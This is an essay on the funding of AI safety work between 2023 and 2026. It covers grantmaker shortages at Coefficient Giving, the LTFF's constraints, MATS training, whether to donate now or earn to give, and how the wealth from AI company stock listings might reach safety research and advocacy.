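Its staff grew more slowly. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated from team lists that the number of programme staff working on catastrophic risks rose to between 2 and 2.5 times its earlier level from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025. To give away more money per person, Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and made larger grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. The largest grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is more than twice the total of Open Philanthropy's recorded AI safety grants in 2022. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million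 for an institute planned by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first talking to him. New organisations can evidently get money quickly now, at least when their founders have strong reputations.

The cautious spending plan also seems to have ended. Reid wrote in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (November 2026) that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, were speeding up their giving overall because they expected much more philanthropic money in the coming years. Coefficient Giving had already said a lack of staff time was the main thing stopping it from doing more.

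Money could become the limit again. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the fortunes of Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn depend heavily on AI. He asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value or revenue, perhaps 80% of it, within two years. One person he consulted would have put the chance above 10%.

### The argument over grantmakers in 2026

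In March 2026 Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team for another funder, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world were working full-time on AI safety grants. He had spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it, so his own experience is better evidence. He had regularly seen proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

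In May his former head of team, Luke Muehlhauser, made the case more strongly in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser 2026). He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually "just sit in an account for another year". Coefficient Giving, which was looking for at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists at the time, gave a lower figure, an average of over $10 million a year per grantmaker. Muehlhauser was writing to attract applicants, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But he also said that hiring rounds routinely ended with fewer hires than planned, and he had just extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

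The writer Scott Alexander didn't see why money should go unspent. He named five organisations, including METR and Apollo, that he thought could use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hired temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, who gave away millions after a month or two of work. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach worked, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop using it if it didn't.

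Muehlhauser gave several reasons why good organisations might still lack money. Some were waiting for Coefficient Giving to look at them, or had only recently found a use for more money. Others wanted to rely less on Coefficient Giving, but money from other donors was harder to find. Some could do good with more money, but not enough good to meet Coefficient Giving's bar for funding. Only the first two reasons concern staff time. So even in 2026, the bar and a shortage of other donors kept some organisations from growing.

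Alexander also asked why the many bright young people who wanted such jobs couldn't fill them. Hazell had told him that the hardest people to find were those with perhaps six or more years' experience who could set strategy and manage others. Muehlhauser replied that recent graduates had done well on his team, but that he could take on only so many without more managers. One reader noted that the graduates Muehlhauser named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Coefficient Giving has since begun trying out beginners through MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* as well, which offers fellows work as junior grantmakers.

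Another critic questioned whether grantmakers were in short supply. About 1,400 people worked on AI safety and there were about 50 grantmakers, so each grantmaker had 28 workers to cover, or about three organisations of typical size. Many of the 1,400 worked for AI companies or governments and needed no grants, and many grants were simple renewals. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the count should include everyone who could work in the field if they had funding. The critic wasn't convinced, and suggested that if money was plentiful, some grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves.

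Much of the disagreement comes from a change in what grantmakers do. In 2023 Cotra couldn't keep up with existing proposals. By 2026 Muehlhauser wanted most of his new staff to work on strategy and on finding founders for projects that nobody had proposed. This work takes far more time per dollar than judging an application. Coefficient Giving had closed its open call for AI governance projects partly to free staff for it, and in September launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. Muehlhauser acknowledged that founders were scarce too, but thought grantmakers could find more of them if they had time to search.

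Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, wrote before Open Philanthropy changed its name that millions of dollars were available for right-of-centre policy groups working on catastrophic AI risk, but that years of searching had turned up only a few good enough to fund. Before 2023, grantmakers had told Wentworth much the same about the whole alignment field.

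## What followed for donors and independent researchers?

Wentworth advised people to donate now, reconsider earning to give, make fewer training grants and ask for less money. All of this advice depended on an extra dollar paying for a project that would otherwise not happen. In 2023 that was true at the LTFF and Lightspeed but mostly false at Open Philanthropy, so where a donor gave mattered a great deal.

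### Donating now

The case for donating quickly was strongest at the LTFF. Caleb Parikh, discussing the fund's appeal for donations, guessed that $100 now was as useful to it as $140 in three months or $350 in six months. The $350 figure mostly reflects the end of Open Philanthropy's match. With the match, $100 brought in $300, so he was roughly equating $300 now with $350 in six months. He called the numbers gut impressions, based partly on the larger donations he expected towards the end of the year.

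Some commenters under *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* wanted more funders as well as more money. One from FAR AI, an alignment research organisation, pointed out that most people's funding came directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy handled this power carefully, for instance by making a final grant to organisations it stopped supporting, but still considered the dependence unhealthy. Nonlinear, which had just run a grant round for a network of donors, reported about 500 applications, mostly from people who hadn't applied to funders like the Long-Term Future Fund. An extra funder can evidently reach projects the others never see, although nobody said how many of the 500 applications were good.

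An LTFF manager made a fuller case for small funders in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (2024). Most large funders wouldn't make grants below a few hundred thousand dollars, so the LTFF was the obvious place, and sometimes the only place, for many technical researchers outside the AI companies to apply. At about $100,000 per person a year, $1 million would support five to ten people in training and two to five full-time independent researchers. The manager also wanted to fund some researchers who didn't depend on AI companies, because people who hope to work for a company may hesitate to criticise it.

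One reader asked why the LTFF didn't leave early-career grants to Open Philanthropy and concentrate on projects that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund. Another commenter named some, including campaigns to pause AI, a right-leaning AI think tank and work on digital sentience. These examples are more persuasive for a donor, because a gift to a project that a larger funder would have supported a month later mainly saves that funder money.

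Donors could only follow this advice if they knew which funders were short of money. One commenter, who was choosing between earning to give and research, wanted grantmakers to publish forecasts and say how much money they would trade for an extra weekly hour of a researcher's time. In August 2023 another LessWrong user published a plea for more transparency about funding shortfalls. The LTFF published its shortfall that month and donors responded within weeks, so openness seems to have worked. The fund was less open with applicants. It had put about the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar on hold because it was unsure of its future income, and a commenter on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* had just spoken to an applicant who didn't know about the hold.

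### Earning to give

Wentworth warned that committing to earning to give would be a bet that the funding shortage would last. A well-paid career takes years to build, and the donations would do little good if other funders had ended the shortage by then.

Earning to give would have looked like a poor bet in 2021, when Benjamin Todd wrote that he would typically prefer a good hire in certain key roles to a new donor giving $400,000 to $4 million a year. For leadership roles, he wrote, the donor would often have to give more than $10 million. A commenter cited these figures as an argument against earning to give. Others replied that Todd had assumed a funding overhang, and that the highest figures applied only to people who direct a lot of money or staff, while an ordinary researcher would be worth much less.

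The FAR AI commenter would still rather hire a good enough candidate than receive that person's donations, but said the comparison had become much closer. People with high earning potential and little aptitude for safety research might now do more good as donors. An engineer who earns $300,000 and gives away $100,000 can support one independent researcher for a year. This does more good than switching to research if the researcher is better at the work than the engineer would be and would otherwise have gone without funding. In 2021, the researcher would usually have been funded anyway.

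Organisations could also increase their income without donors. The FAR AI commenter admitted that FAR AI managed its cash poorly, and suggested moving idle cash from current accounts that paid no interest to government money-market funds that paid about 5%. An organisation that moved $2 million would earn about $100,000 a year, as much as the engineer gives.

Another commenter thought Wentworth had made the bet sound riskier than it was. Someone earning to give could invest when the field had plenty of money and donate when it next ran short, so their savings would still be useful if the shortage ended and later returned. This suits the LTFF, which prefers its donors to do the saving. But the donor's investments may fall just when the field needs them, as technology shares and cryptocurrencies did in 2022. The plan works best for someone whose savings don't depend on the same companies as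 the large funders' wealth.

By late 2026, earning to give for technical alignment research had mostly turned out to be a poor choice. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined shareholdings of about 5,300 employees at the AI company Anthropic at $232 billion. That is an average of about $44 million each, or more than 400 years of the engineer's donations. Most employees probably hold much less than the average, but a few donors from this group could easily outspend everyone who took Wentworth's suggestion.

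### Training and recruitment

Training grants make most sense when funders have more money than researchers to fund, because when money is short, each new graduate joins the queue for it. Wentworth was one of 15 mentors that summer at MATS, whose graduates were joining the queue for LTFF grants.

*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that MATS was short of money too. The programme received 461 applications, and 60 people took part in the main research phase. The organisers considered mentors' time the main limit, but they also couldn't afford as many participants as the mentors were willing to take.

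Many participants then applied to the LTFF, using parts of the research plans that MATS had required them to write. An LTFF grantmaker ran a workshop on how the fund made decisions and how little money it had. At the start of the programme 70% of participants lacked confidence in writing grant proposals, and by the end 80% felt confident.

MATS also offered a four-month extension and accepted 25 of the 33 people who applied. It considered mentors' endorsements, research plans and whether applicants had secured outside funding, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. MATS treated an outside grant as independent evidence of quality, so an LTFF rejection caused by lack of money could also hurt someone's chances of getting the extension.

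The next cohort had similar success with the extension. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 50 people applied and 36 got in. By the end of that programme, fewer participants saw proposal writing as an obstacle to their careers, but more saw funding as one. This fits Wentworth's reasoning, though some may simply have learned how hard grants were to get. In the comments, a MATS organiser said that the programme had enough money for its summer 2024 plans, but that many graduates who tried to start projects had great difficulty raising any.

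The weakness of Wentworth's advice is that new researchers take time to train, so a field that cuts training during a funding shortage will have fewer people ready when the money returns. In this case it returned quickly. MATS received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, according to *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* (2026). A small fund with an empty account was right to put trained applicants first in 2023, but the field as a whole would have been worse off if it had followed the same rule for long.

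The LTFF made fewer grants to beginners changing careers. Its manager explained in late 2024 that MATS and introductory courses now provided much of that support, often better than a grant did. But more than two-thirds of each MATS cohort usually still applied to the LTFF, so the programmes had moved much of the demand for grants to later in people's careers.

### Asking for less

Wentworth was tentative about smaller requests because grantmakers had always told him that most people asked for too little. One reader replied that applicants could still ask for a lot and explain what they would do with more or less money, since a funder can pay part of the sum. That seems the better advice when the application form allows it, because applicants who name only a low figure give up the chance of a larger grant. Lightspeed, for example, asked for both a default and a maximum budget, and its average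 grant was well below the average request.

In the discussion of the LTFF's appeal, a donor suggested a different way to save money. If $100 now was worth $140 in three months, the fund could pay part of each grant immediately and the rest after larger donations arrived. The donor would rather support 14 researchers this way than pay 10 in full up front.

An LTFF manager objected that independent researchers already struggled with 12-month grants. On three-month grants, many would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and some would leave for universities or companies. Project leaders would struggle to hire anyone, and it might be impossible to fund a graduate student for part of a semester. The donor agreed that these were real drawbacks but thought 40% was a lot to give up.

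The two were partly talking about different things. The manager was comparing money in the bank with a larger gift that a donor was privately considering. The manager said that if donors made firm promises, the fund could probably borrow against them and make full-length grants immediately. Short grants would have worked fairly well in autumn 2023, because donations did arrive. But the managers couldn't have known that in August, and if the money hadn't come, the fund would have had 14 unfinished projects instead of 10 finished ones.

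Other commenters advised independent researchers to join organisations or form their own, which would save grantmakers time and make the researchers look more credible. But a Google DeepMind employee, commenting on the winter MATS retrospective, was sceptical of inexperienced researchers starting organisations and thought they would learn more in a job. Someone else suggested working with professors, who can apply for grants that individuals can't get, though most professors probably had as many people to mentor as they could manage.

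### Government money

When a commenter asked about public funding, Wentworth said he would rather the field had no new money. Politicians can't judge alignment research, he argued, so they would spend for political reasons or defer to whoever passed for an expert. With $100 billion a year, useless projects would soon make up more than 90% of the field, and the people running them would set its standards. Medicine can withstand this because clinical trials eventually show what works, but alignment has no comparable test. He also expected public money to speed up the development of more powerful AI. One critic pointed to France, whose many publicly funded permanent posts had helped it win 13 Fields Medals to America's 15, and said Wentworth's own work resembled academic mathematics. Another noted that machine learning is huge, largely publicly funded and still makes progress. The defence of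 Wentworth was that anyone competent can check a proof, whereas an alignment paper may contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. His worry is therefore more plausible for theoretical work than for experiments. It also applies to any rich funder who can't tell good research from bad, and one critic said the existing private grantmakers mostly relied on superficial signs too.

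### Donors in 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values those shares at $112 billion. Giving 1% of that to AI safety in a single year would roughly match what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares with its own, and plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund.

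Little of this money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the $112 billion would halve if the share price did. Much of it will also go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies will then depend on how highly investors value them. Before the listing, one commenter recalled that people had left well-paid jobs to start safety organisations when FTX's money became available, and that the money was gone months later.

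*Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* recommends that donors who want to give now fund political advocacy. It argues that the field is "flush with money, yet starving for advocacy" because large funders prefer research charities. In the United States, donations to these charities are tax-deductible, but the charities can do only limited lobbying. Groups registered under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can lobby freely, but gifts to them aren't deductible. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity saves about $341,000 in federal tax, so giving $659,000 to a lobbying group would cost the same.

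*AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors* contrasts the $310,000 that the largest AI safety lobbying group spent on lobbying in 2025 with more than $100 million from the AI industry. That gap doesn't show how well the group could use more money, and some of the groups the post recommends aren't obviously short of money. One started with $20 million from Anthropic, another accepts only gifts of at least $100,000, and a commenter on the post believed that a third, AIPN, had funding for most of 2026.

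Readers also disputed where the shortage lay. One said advocacy charities with tax-deductible status were short of money too, so the real divide was between research and advocacy. Another listed several policy grants of more than $1 million in Coefficient Giving's records that the post had missed. The general point still seems right, and *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) had also concluded that advocacy was far more neglected than technical research. A small donor in 2026 can probably do more for an advocacy group that large funders avoid than for a research organisation they already support, but the donor should first ask the group how it would use the money.

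### Independent researchers in 2026

It is much less clear that unknown independent researchers have benefited from the new money. They can no longer apply to the LTFF, which took applications year-round. Less than two years before it closed, its manager wrote that proposed replacements tended to shut down early or do only part of its work. The Transformative AI Fund and Lightcone Commons are now the natural places to try, though the LTFF's legal difficulties may make them wary of grants to individuals. Researchers can also post projects for donors on Manifund, an online platform, but according to the LTFF's manager in 2024, applicants there had to make everything public and had no guarantee that any funder would look at their proposals.

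For a beginner without the reputation to win quick grants from Coefficient Giving, a programme like MATS is probably a better first step than a personal grant, because it provides time to produce a first paper and a mentor who can vouch for the work. However, MATS admitted only about 15% of applicants to its training phase in summer 2023, slightly below the LTFF's 19% acceptance rate over the following year.
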